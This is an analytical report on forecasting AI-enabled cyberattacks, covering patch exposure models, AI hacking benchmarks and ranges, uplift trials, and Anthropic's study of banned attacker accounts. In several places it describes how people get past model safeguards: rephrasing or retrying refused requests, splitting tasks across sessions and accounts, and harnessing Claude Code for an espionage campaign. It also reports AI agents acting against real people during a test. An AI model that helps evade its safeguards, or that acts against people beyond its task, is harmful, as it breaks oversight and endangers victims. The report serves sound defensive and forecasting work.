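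The dates are rough too. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes that the date of first use is often secret, or public only to the nearest month or quarter, so real attacks probably start earlier than the series suggests. Missing slow cases have the opposite effect, making the averages for recent years too low. For example, if attackers first use a flaw from late 2025 in 2027, adding it then will raise the 2025 average.

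Even an accurate mean can mislead. Suppose attackers first use nine of ten flaws five days after the fix is released and the tenth 115 days before, so the mean is −7 days. A company that installs every fix on day 4 has no exposure to the first nine flaws and 119 days of exposure to the tenth, but an estimate based on the mean would be 11 days for each.

The spread in exploitation times also affects comparisons over time. If attackers used half of the 2018 flaws on the day of the fix and half 126 days later, the mean would still be 63 days. But with a 30-day patching half-life, the average exposure would be 23 days, compared with 10 if every attack had started on day 63. A rise in average exposure to 50 days would then be slightly more than a doubling, rather than the fivefold increase calculated from the two means alone.

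A further problem is that the first attack may touch very few systems. At least two groups used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software as a zero-day in 2025, and three more joined in after the patches came out in late July. A more general formula allows for this:

$$\text{expected break-ins} = M \int r(t)\,S(t)\,dt$$

Here $M$ is the number of systems attackers can reach and $r(t)$ is the rate at which they break into those still unpatched. If one espionage group uses a zero-day against twenty targets, $r(t)$ is very small until the fix makes the flaw public and criminals start using it too. Most of the break-ins then come after the fix, even though the time to exploit is negative, and fast patching would prevent them.

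### How fast organisations patch

Verizon's patching figures cover flaws in the KEV catalog, a list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited that the US cybersecurity agency CISA maintains. The more than 13,000 organisations in the data fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. They left 16% entirely unpatched, up from 12%, and fixed the rest on only some machines. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

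Qualys, a company that sells patching software, supplied Verizon with more than a billion records on the same flaws. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), written for Qualys, reports that the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it held steady at 9 days. Qualys counts each flaw on each machine separately, while Verizon's 43 days run until an organisation has patched its last affected machine, so the two figures are compatible. If each machine has a 9-day half-life and owners patch the machines independently, an organisation with 20 of them would typically need about 44 days to finish. The time to a full fix is the better figure for forecasting how many organisations suffer a break-in, because an attacker needs only one unpatched machine to get in.

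The Qualys records also give a survival curve, which shows the share of cases still open over time. In 2025, owners still had 35% of cases open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, compared with 27% in 2024 and 45% in 2022. Owners therefore patched a larger share within four weeks in 2025 than in 2022, but the number of cases still open at that point grew from 31 million to 184 million because the total grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million. Abbasi concludes that no further investment in staff or tools can close the gap without automation, which Qualys sells.

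Verizon suggests that patching speed may have a limit, because owners fixed only 30% to 40% of cases in the first week whatever the year or the volume. Alex Pinto, the report's lead author, said that "patch faster" is now impossible advice, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. The data seem to fit a delay better than a shortage of capacity. If teams could handle only a fixed number of cases per week, an eightfold load would have cut the first-week share sharply, but it barely moved. Waiting for tests, approvals and the next maintenance slot would produce a stable share like this. In 2025, though, owners fell behind in the three weeks after the first, so capacity may matter more at that stage.

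These numbers are an imperfect fit for the exposure formula. Qualys starts measuring when CISA lists a flaw, which happens only after CISA has evidence of attacks, so the curve misses any exposure before the listing. It also doesn't count early patching, which accounted for 12% of cases in 2025 and 17% in 2024. The curve drops quickly at first and then levels off at about 9%, so a single half-life can't describe it.

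In a rough fit to the 2025 curve, owners patch 91% of systems with a half-life of 15.5 days and leave the other 9% unpatched all year. Mean exposure over the year is then 53 days, and the unpatched systems contribute 33 of them. Halving the half-life for the 91% would reduce the mean by about 10 days, while patching half of the neglected systems at the normal pace would reduce it by about 15.

Attackers also keep exploiting old flaws. Of the 1,526 flaws in the catalog in February 2026, Verizon's partner detected attacks on 991 over the previous twelve months. Nearly half of those were under attack almost every day, and most of that group dated from before 2024. For the rest, activity fades. Across six years of data, the chance of another attack within 30 days fell by about half once a flaw had gone 30 days without one. It roughly halved again at 90 days, and once more at around nine months.

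### Most published flaws never see a known attack

Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) counts more than 351,000 entries in the CVE list, the public register of software vulnerabilities. CISA's KEV catalog contains about 0.4% as many. This is a lower bound on the share that attackers have used, since many attacks go unnoticed and CISA lists only flaws with reliable evidence of exploitation. Still, Mandiant knew of no attacks on 72% of the flaws from 2023 that had public exploit code.

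Mandiant's analysts found that how hard a flaw is to exploit and how valuable it is to attackers predict the timing of exploitation better than media coverage or the release of exploit code. Attackers quickly automated attacks on a simple flaw in a WordPress payments plugin. A flaw in Fortinet's network equipment took them much longer, despite immediate publicity and public exploits, because they had to get past several layers of memory protection. Of these factors, AI seems most likely to change difficulty. If models can do the hard work of exploiting a flaw like Fortinet's, a forecast based on the historical share of flaws exploited will be too low.

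The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), maintained by the industry body FIRST, gives a daily estimate of the probability that each CVE entry will be exploited in the next 30 days. A forecaster can add these probabilities to get the expected number of exploited flaws. If a company has 1,000 open flaws with a score of 0.5% each, attackers should use about five of them somewhere in the world within a month. The sum doesn't predict the number of break-ins at the company, because EPSS doesn't account for whether the company's machines are reachable or worth attacking. The scores also come from a model trained on past attacks, so they may lag if AI changes which flaws attackers choose.

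### When a patching backlog grows without limit

The number of flaws to patch rose sharply in 2026. According to Epoch AI (2026), 21 major software and hardware organisations published about 1,550 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in June and 2,500 in July. The monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April was about 490. Easier discovery and greater interest in looking almost certainly both explain some of the rise. Epoch AI's count leaves out flaws that finders haven't yet made public, and Anthropic claims that Project Glasswing alone has identified more than 10,000 flaws in these severity classes.

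Disclosures can rise fivefold without a fivefold rise in attacks. When defenders find a flaw first, the fix usually comes out with the disclosure, and attackers may not have the time or interest to exploit the flaw. If the number of flaws they can turn into attacks stays constant, the share of disclosed flaws that are exploited falls by four fifths. If AI makes it easy enough to build an exploit from every fix, that share may stay the same and the number of exploited flaws may rise fivefold. A forecaster can't tell from the disclosure count alone which of these cases is closer to the truth.

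A patching backlog keeps growing whenever the average number of fixes arriving exceeds the team's capacity, however small the excess. Suppose a team can handle 100 fixes a month and 120 arrive. The backlog grows by 20 a month, so after a year 240 fixes are waiting, and a new one at the back of the queue waits 2.4 months.

Delays grow well before that point, because fixes arrive in bursts and some take longer than others. In the simplest queue with random arrivals and random handling times, the average time from arrival to completion is

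$$\frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

where $\mu$ is capacity and $\lambda$ is the arrival rate. With a capacity of 100 a month, the average is a day and a half at 80 arrivals, six days at 95 and a month at 99. A 24% rise in workload has made the delay twenty times as long. So a team that looked comfortable in 2025 could fall badly behind in 2026 with far less than a fivefold increase.

Something similar has already happened to people who receive reports of flaws. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes backlogs that forced programmes that reward people for finding bugs to close, including the one run by cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data.

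The queue model probably overstates the danger for companies that install fixes. One browser update can repair dozens of flaws with a single restart, so 2,500 disclosures create far fewer than 2,500 patching jobs. If attackers will exploit only one or two of the flaws covered by the 120 monthly fixes, a team that identifies those fixes and installs them first can let the rest wait with little harm. The typical organisation in Verizon's data had 16 KEV flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11, which is manageable if the team can identify them in time.

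### Scoring an organisation's defences

Patching is one part of defender maturity, which is how fully an organisation has put in place the controls to prevent, detect and recover from attacks. Organisations often score themselves against a published framework, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST, which has four tiers from "Partial" to "Adaptive". Insurers assess applicants with a questionnaire. Security-rating firms scan a company's internet-facing systems for outdated software and insecure settings, then give it a rating similar to a credit score. Scan results are harder to embellish than questionnaire answers, but a scan can't show whether anyone reads the alerts or whether the backups work.

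Insurers and rating firms often report that organisations with better scores have fewer incidents. This helps insurers price policies, but it is much weaker evidence that a given control prevents incidents, because firms that have the control also differ in other ways, most clearly in size. In the following illustration, a control halves the risk for both small and large firms.

| | Firms with the control | Incident rate | Firms without it | Incident rate |
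|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 200 | 1% | 800 | 2% |
| Large | 800 | 10% | 200 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 8.2% | 1,000 | 5.6% |

In the combined data, firms with the control have nearly 50% more incidents. Large firms are more likely to have the control and, as Chubb's claims data suggest, much more likely to suffer an attack. Comparing firms of similar size removes the distortion caused by firm size.

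Self-reported data can cause a different error, making security controls look less effective than they are. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A company that uses it for email but not for remote access might truthfully report that it has MFA. Verizon found that 37% of organisations in one dataset had at least one administrator account with MFA switched off on a cloud service. Suppose MFA halves a 10% risk, but 30% of the firms that claim to have it have left a gap that makes it useless. The average risk among firms that claim to have MFA will be 6.5%, so it will seem to cut risk by 35% instead of 50%.

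Other biases can make a control look better than it is. Firms that adopt MFA also tend to keep backups and train staff, so a study of MFA alone will overstate its effect. Selection by insurers may instead hide part of a control's benefit. If an insurer accepts firms without MFA only when they are strong in other respects, MFA will seem less important in its claims data. Companies with better monitoring also find more of their own break-ins, which complicates all such comparisons. In Mandiant's cases, victims spotted the intruders themselves 52% of the time in 2025, up from 43%, and a rise like that can increase recorded incidents with no increase in attacks.

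Data on breached organisations aren't enough to measure exposure, because they leave out firms whose defences worked. In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk analyst Tony Martin-Vegue suggests using the breach data as a baseline and adjusting it for each organisation, though he doesn't say by how much. He gives most weight to the organisation's own incident history, penetration tests (break-ins that a company commissions to find its weaknesses), how its controls compare with those that failed elsewhere, and its ability to detect attacks.

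A simple way to account for a company's incident history is to treat the base rate as a record of past years and add the company's own record to it. A base rate of 5% a year is equivalent to one incident in 20 years. If the company had one incident in the last three years, the combined record is two incidents in 23 years, or 8.7% a year. If it had none, the estimate is 4.3%. The choice of 20 years is a judgement about how much firms differ from one another, and using two incidents in 40 years instead would give the company's own history less weight. Any further adjustment for controls should compare the company with the average firm in the base-rate data, because comparing it with a firm that has no defences would count the average firm's controls twice.

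### Sectors, small firms and machines without a fix

Unpatched flaws matter more in some sectors than in others. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 42% of breaches in retail, 38% in manufacturing, 22% in finance and 20% in healthcare. If AI doubled the number of break-ins by this route and changed nothing else, breaches would rise by 42% in retail and 20% in healthcare. The shares depend on which cases reach Verizon, so small differences between sectors mean little.

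Larger firms were probably at greater risk of ransomware than small ones, which agrees with the British survey, although Verizon says that ransomware hits small organisations disproportionately. About 96% of the ransomware victims of known size in Verizon's data had fewer than 1,000 employees, but firms of that size make up well over 99% of all businesses. Small firms may still suffer more from each attack, as they have fewer people and less money to recover with.

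Some equipment never gets a fix. Between June and October 2025, Verizon's internet scans found 45,000 to 50,000 wireless modems that their makers no longer support and whose control pages anyone could reach. The report discusses them as a threat to mining, energy and utility companies, which use such devices to connect remote sites. The survival curve for these modems stays at 100%, and they remain exposed until the owner replaces them or isolates them from the rest of the network. Attackers often use them as relays for attacks on others, so much of the harm may never appear in the owner's losses.

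Patching doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) describes attackers installing backdoors on network devices that can't run standard detection software. Intrusions involving one such backdoor, BRICKSTORM, lasted 393 days on average, while many companies keep their logs for only 90 days. The exposure window measures the opportunity to get in, so a forecast of espionage losses needs a separate estimate of how long intruders stay.

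Software patches can't fix weak passwords or excessive permissions. In outside suppliers' cloud systems, half of these problems remained unfixed after almost eight months.

### Faster patching with AI

AI can shorten both the time it takes to write a fix and the time it takes to install it. For the three most common categories of flaw, Verizon found that developers typically took six to seven months to fix half of the cases in their own code. If AI cuts that time, attackers have less time to use flaws that they found first. But every released fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, as GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits demonstrated. If fixes are released sooner but not installed any faster, flaws that almost nobody knew about could become public before users are protected.

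Faster installation reduces exposure directly. In the earlier example, attacks started on day 5 and the half-life was 30 days, which gave a mean exposure of 39 days. If AI lets attackers start on the day of the fix but also halves the half-life to 15 days, mean exposure falls to 22 days. Exposure falls overall because attackers could start at most five days earlier. This result depends on owners using the faster tools, including the owners of the neglected 9%.

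Installing updates quickly is risky because a bad update can do as much damage as an attack. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Suppose a company installs 200 updates a year and tests each one for ten days, and one in a thousand would cause a $1 million outage if it weren't tested. Dropping the tests would cost an expected $200,000 a year. Dropping them only for the 16 updates that fix KEV flaws would cost an expected $16,000. If each day of exposure to such a flaw carries a 0.02% chance of a $1 million break-in, installing those 16 updates ten days sooner would save an expected $32,000.

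For the other 184 updates, whether to skip the test depends on the chance that attackers will use the flaw during those ten days. Skipping it costs an expected $1,000 in outages per update and saves $2,000 if attackers do use the flaw, so it is worthwhile only when that chance is above 50%. AI could change the decision by making attacks on ordinary flaws more likely, or by testing updates well enough that fewer fail.

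## Measuring what AI adds to an attacker's abilities

How often attackers turn an ordinary flaw into a break-in depends partly on how good their AI is. Researchers measure the AI's ability by giving models individual hacking tasks, by having them attack simulated company networks, and by running trials in which some people have AI and others don't. In the four-factor product, the first two kinds of test mostly inform $p$, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the cost of an attempt, which limits $a$. Trials with people also inform $N$, because they can show whether AI lets beginners carry out attacks they couldn't before.

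### Tasks with a flag at the end

In capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions, security teams break into deliberately flawed systems to find a secret string of text, the flag. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tests AI models on 40 challenges from four of these competitions. In one challenge, the model gets the address of a login page and a copy of the website's code. It has to find two mistakes in the code, use them to log in, and submit the flag. The model scores 1 for the right flag and 0 otherwise.

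Cybench measures a challenge's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it, which ranges from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. In 2024, no model working without hints solved a challenge that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was solving all 35 of the challenges that Anthropic ran, in all ten attempts at each. Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative about the best models.

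A test is saturated when the best models score close to the maximum. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) uses a scale that helps to show what this does to a forecast. A gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten:

$$\frac{p_2}{1-p_2} = 10 \times \frac{p_1}{1-p_1}$$

On 40 equally hard tasks, a gain of this size takes a model from solving 4 to solving 21, or from 20 to 36. A model that already solves 36 gains fewer than four more, and after that a further tenfold improvement does not show in the score. A forecaster who plotted the raw score would see progress slow and stop while the models kept improving at the same rate.

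Saturated benchmarks misled some people in the spring of 2026 into arguing that GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traces the error partly to these benchmarks, on which both models scored near the maximum, and partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview. On an index of about fifteen benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, the released version was seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The index mostly covers building exploits for known flaws. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so forecasts of new zero-days rest on much weaker test data.

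*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 25 real software systems with 40 flaws for which companies had paid outside researchers between $10 and $30,485. A model has to find a flaw, or exploit or repair one it has been told about. A discovery counts if the model's attack works on the flawed version of the software and fails on at least one repaired version, which shows which flaw the model used. With up to three tries per task, the best agents succeeded at 12.5% of the discovery tasks, 67.5% of the exploit tasks and 90% of the repair tasks. Those results are from models of early 2025 and are badly out of date, but measuring attack and repair on the same software is still a good idea, since counterfactual harm depends on both.

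The software around a model can matter as much as the model. OpenAI's o3 repaired 90% of the flaws when it ran inside the company's coding tool, but 35% when it ran inside the researchers' simpler agent. A forecaster who compares an old model in a simple agent with a new model in a good tool will overestimate how much the model itself has improved.

BountyBench's dollar values don't measure $L$, the loss per successful attack. A bounty is what a company pays for a report of a flaw, and a flaw in widely used software that earns a $500 bounty could cost users millions. The $9,700 total for discoveries combines the results of eight agents, so it counts a flaw once for each agent that found it. The best single agent's discoveries were worth $3,720 in bounties.

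Counting successful trials can also overstate how many flaws a model can exploit. Anthropic ran 250 trials in which models tried to exploit crashes in an old version of Firefox, starting from 50 categories of crash. Almost every successful run by Mythos Preview used the same two bugs. A model that reliably exploits two flaws threatens fewer systems than one that exploits fifty, even if both succeed in the same share of trials.

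### Simulated company networks

A real intrusion links many tasks together. AISI tests this with "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines with a 32-step path from a foothold inside the network to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

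GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts a few weeks later, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Anthropic had expected rivals to need six to eighteen months. AISI later gave GPT-5.5's result as 3 of 10, and a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10. That version also completed "Cooling Tower", a range built around industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had solved that range before.

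Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so these results can't show which model was better in April. The full-completion rate can also jump when skill improves only gradually. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a model had to pass every one, it would finish 3% of the time with a 90% chance of passing each step, 27% with a 96% chance, and 52% with a 98% chance. The average number of steps completed rises earlier and more smoothly, which makes it the better early indicator.

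### How fast time horizons double

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, where length is the time human experts take. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a probability of 80% and gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes, so the model should succeed four times out of five on similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

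If the horizon starts at $H_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it is

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/d}$$

AISI estimated the doubling time $d$ at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. The horizon grows 2.8-fold in a year at the slower rate and 5.9-fold at the faster one. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take 39 months at the slower rate and 23 months at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

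The test suite was also running out of tasks hard enough to test the best models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, because without the limit success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. The published horizons therefore describe models on a small token budget, and an attacker who paid for more tokens would get better performance. A doubling time can help forecast when models will do tasks of a certain length unaided, but it doesn't imply that attacks or losses will double on the same schedule.

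### A network with no planted way in

One possible criticism of the earlier ranges is that their designers deliberately included a successful attack route for the model to find. AISI spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps and advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It has stronger security controls, automated protection on its machines, and no such deliberate route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

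*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Median time and cost were 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

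Even twelve successes in twelve attempts leave some doubt about reliability, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would achieve that about one time in twenty. But the gap between these models and GPT-5.6 Sol is too large to be due to chance. At $168 per attempt, a thousand attempts would cost $168,000 in computing, which would hardly hold back a successful ransomware group.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the ways Zero Energy was still easier than a real target. No staff watched for intruders, AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections for technical reasons, and the software lacked fixes from September onwards. A router error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual today. However, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network, so these weaknesses alone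 didn't make it easy.

Tests on real software support the same conclusion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including some in widely used software and mobile devices.

### Trials with people

None of these tests shows how much a person gains from AI, which would require a control group. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, an American research institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants, some novices and some with technical skills, attempted three complete attack chains. Half had access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

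Most of the estimated gains were not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices' gains were largest on the opening questions, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as a sign that AI helped with basic skills and motivation rather than throughout the attack. The model refused at least one request from half of the participants who had AI.

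The lack of a statistically significant difference here does not show that AI had no effect. As an illustration, suppose there are 40 novices in each group, and 30% finish without AI and 48% with it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference then runs from about −3 to +39 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting an 18-point gain, the researchers would need about 110 novices in each group, which is more than the 80 in the whole example trial. The harder chains don't settle the question either, because both groups score close to zero on them, which hides differences just as scores near the maximum would.

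A month after the trial was published, RAND released a follow-up with a very different result. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no real security knowledge, and people stepped in only when a process got stuck.

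Both results can be right because the studies measured different things. In the trial, participants used AI as a chatbot. They had to understand its advice, act on it and work out what had gone wrong when it failed, all within eight hours. In the follow-up, Claude Code ran the commands and corrected its own mistakes, so the user's lack of skill mattered much less. The follow-up also used newer models, so RAND's two studies can't show how much of the difference came from the models and how much from the way they were used. No novices took part in the follow-up, so it is an inference that a beginner could do the same, but a fairly safe one if the beginner can install Claude Code.

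The trial was already out of date when RAND published it in late May 2026, because it tested models from August 2025 or earlier. If cyber time horizons doubled every 4.7 months, they grew nearly fourfold between those dates. Forecasters should treat the trial's estimates as the uplift from chatbots in 2025, and shouldn't apply them to 2027. The control group's results will stay useful for longer, because people without AI haven't changed much. Any new agent can attempt the same challenges, and researchers can compare its results with the control group's.

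The follow-up also changes who gains most. If an agent can finish an attack chain alone, a novice who would otherwise have failed sees their chance of success rise by nearly the agent's full success rate, while an expert who would have succeeded anyway only saves time. That could raise $N$ if enough novices want to carry out attacks.

### From the test to a real target

A range result covers only part of an intrusion. In "The Last Ones" the model starts inside the network, so a 60% completion rate doesn't account for the chance of getting in. Models are also given a goal. On Zero Energy they had to take over one specified administrator account, whereas a ransomware group has to work out which files the victim can't do without and then get paid.

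The lack of defenders probably matters most. If staff have a 5% chance of catching and stopping the attacker at each of 32 steps, a model that never fails a step would succeed 19% of the time. With a 1% chance per step it would succeed 72% of the time, and with a 10% chance only 3%. Nobody knows which figure is realistic for AI attackers, because tests that don't penalize models for setting off alerts don't show how well they can avoid detection. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders, and AISI is planning them. An attacker can also make up for a low success rate by attacking more targets. At a 19% success rate, attacking a hundred companies would produce about 19 victims.

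However, AISI's token limits lower scores, and Zorz notes that better tools, bigger budgets or a human guiding the model could all improve on the Zero Energy results. A range may even underestimate what an attacker could do to a small company with nobody watching its network, though it almost certainly overestimates what one could do to a bank with a round-the-clock security team.

AISI also tests closed models with their safeguards off, an option customers don't have. OpenAI reports that in tests that try to trick the models, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. An attacker can rephrase a refused request and try again, but an intrusion takes many requests, and each attempt gives OpenAI another chance to notice the account.

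Results from different months may not be comparable either. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber test. It paused its riskiest tests, then resumed most of its work around the start of October with tighter controls on internet access (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). If newer models are tested with fewer online resources than older ones were, their scores may understate the improvement.

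### The best model an attacker can use

A forecast should be based on the strongest model's abilities only if attackers can use that model. A criminal may have to choose between a closed model that often refuses to help and a weaker open-weight model that doesn't, so a forecaster should estimate $p$ separately for groups with different access.

AISI found that the open-weight models of mid-2026 trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tests, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lag depends on what counts as catching up. In July, Kimi K3 finished "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so. But UK AISI and CAISI found that it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Its average was much closer to that of Opus 4.6, a model from five months earlier. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it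 from attempting any of this.

For easy tasks, price may matter more than the lag. On tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved, AISI calculated a cost per task of $12.50 for Claude and $0.28 for DeepSeek. An attacker with a fixed budget could run about 45 times as many of those tasks on DeepSeek.

Refusals do little to hinder users of open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, and AISI got past this by retrying a few times. An attacker who runs the model privately can do the same without a developer monitoring them.

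A forecaster can use the lag to estimate when a restricted ability will become freely available. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model that can solve Zero Energy would appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027, or sooner if the count starts from GPT-6 Astra's earlier release. AISI warns that past lags don't show whether open-weight models will repeat the biggest recent jumps. It has so far published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so the first results for open-weight models will test this estimate.

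## Finding out how far attackers already use AI

A model can do harm only through the attackers who use it, and many attackers keep to methods that already work. A forecast therefore needs an estimate of adoption, the share of attacks in which attackers use AI in a given way. If AI multiplies its users' successful attacks by $u$, and those users would have carried out a share $A$ of all successful attacks anyway, AI multiplies the total by

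$$1 + A(u - 1)$$

Suppose AI triples the number of successful attacks by the attackers who use it. If those attackers account for 10% of attacks, the total rises by 20%, and if they account for half, it doubles. A forecaster who tripled the total in the 10% case would get 2.5 times the correct figure. Each attacker affects the total in proportion to their activity, so one large ransomware group that switches to AI can raise it more than a hundred beginners who do the same.

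Nobody observes $A$ directly. AI companies can read what some attackers ask their models to do, but they seldom learn what happened to the victim. Firms that investigate break-ins see the victim's network, where a script written by AI may look like any other script.

### The accounts Anthropic banned

The most detailed evidence from an AI company is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned from Claude between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The study left out other accounts banned for malicious cyber activity in that period because they lacked enough detail to identify the attackers' techniques. The analysts summarised each account's activity and matched the techniques to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, recording 13,873 observations across all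 fourteen tactics.

| What attackers used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Hiding from defenders, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Moving from machine to machine | 6.5% |

Most of this is preparation. Fewer than 12 of the 832 accounts used Claude for remote services, the ordinary tools for logging in to other machines. Intruders used such services in about 31% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to the technique counts in Kutscher. Every intruder in Mandiant's cases had got into a network, whereas many of the banned users may never have reached one, partly because Anthropic's bans stopped some of them while they were still preparing. Even so, the gap suggests that in 2025 attackers did most of their work inside networks without Claude.

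Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or possible impact. Because the parts are added, someone who has built working malware but has no known victim still gets a substantial score, whereas the four-factor product used for expected harm would be zero if any factor were zero. Adding makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate, but Guru and colleagues caution that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. A forecaster can't treat a score of 60 as a 60% success rate or as twice the harm of a 30.

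The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the study to 56% in the second. Over the same period, requests to map user accounts on a network rose by 8.9% and requests to automate data theft by 6.2%, while requests to develop capabilities fell by 12%. These three changes in requests all suggest that attackers used AI more during live attacks, though the changes are much smaller than the rise in risk ratings.

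The share of scores above a threshold can jump even when the average rises only modestly. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), a rise of about 6 points in the average would move the share from 33% to 56%. Some of that rise could come from improvements in Claude. Anthropic released better models during the year, and the score includes the model's contribution, so an attacker who made the same requests with the same intent might have scored higher in the second half.

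Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed to the rise. For detection to explain all of it, Anthropic's chance of catching and documenting a higher-risk account, relative to a low-risk one, would have had to grow about 2.5-fold between the two halves. That seems like a large increase for six months, so attackers' behaviour probably changed.

### What banned accounts can't reveal

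The study can't show what share of attackers use AI, because everyone in it did. The 69% would be the same whether AI users made up 1% of the world's attackers or 90%. The study also leaves out people who used other companies' models, ran an open-weight model privately or avoided detection. If skilled attackers are better at avoiding detection, the sample makes AI-using attackers look less capable than they are.

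The number of accounts may also differ from the number of attackers. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* that some attackers split a malicious task across several AI sessions to get past safeguards. If they spread the sessions over several accounts, one dangerous group could appear in the data as several harmless-looking users.

The espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and labels GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100. The attackers connected Claude Code to standard hacking tools and built software around it that let the model run commands, read the results and choose the next step. The campaign used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used, so a forecaster who tracked only the number of techniques would have missed it. Guru and colleagues conclude that it stood out because of how the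 attackers chained the techniques together, which ATT&CK has no category for.

The GTG-1002 case shows that by September 2025 at least one well-resourced group could use a public model to run most of an intrusion. We can learn almost nothing from one case about how common such attacks were, but we can use its date to measure how long other attackers take to do the same.

### What investigators see

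Mandiant's judgement rests on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025. Kutscher writes that the company doesn't consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI", and that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures. Attackers' use of AI could still be widespread, since this judgement is only about what caused the breaches. Mandiant saw attackers use AI to study targets, deceive people and write malware. One password-stealing program, QUIETVAULT, looked for AI tools already installed on the victim's machine and gave them a prepared prompt to search for configuration files.

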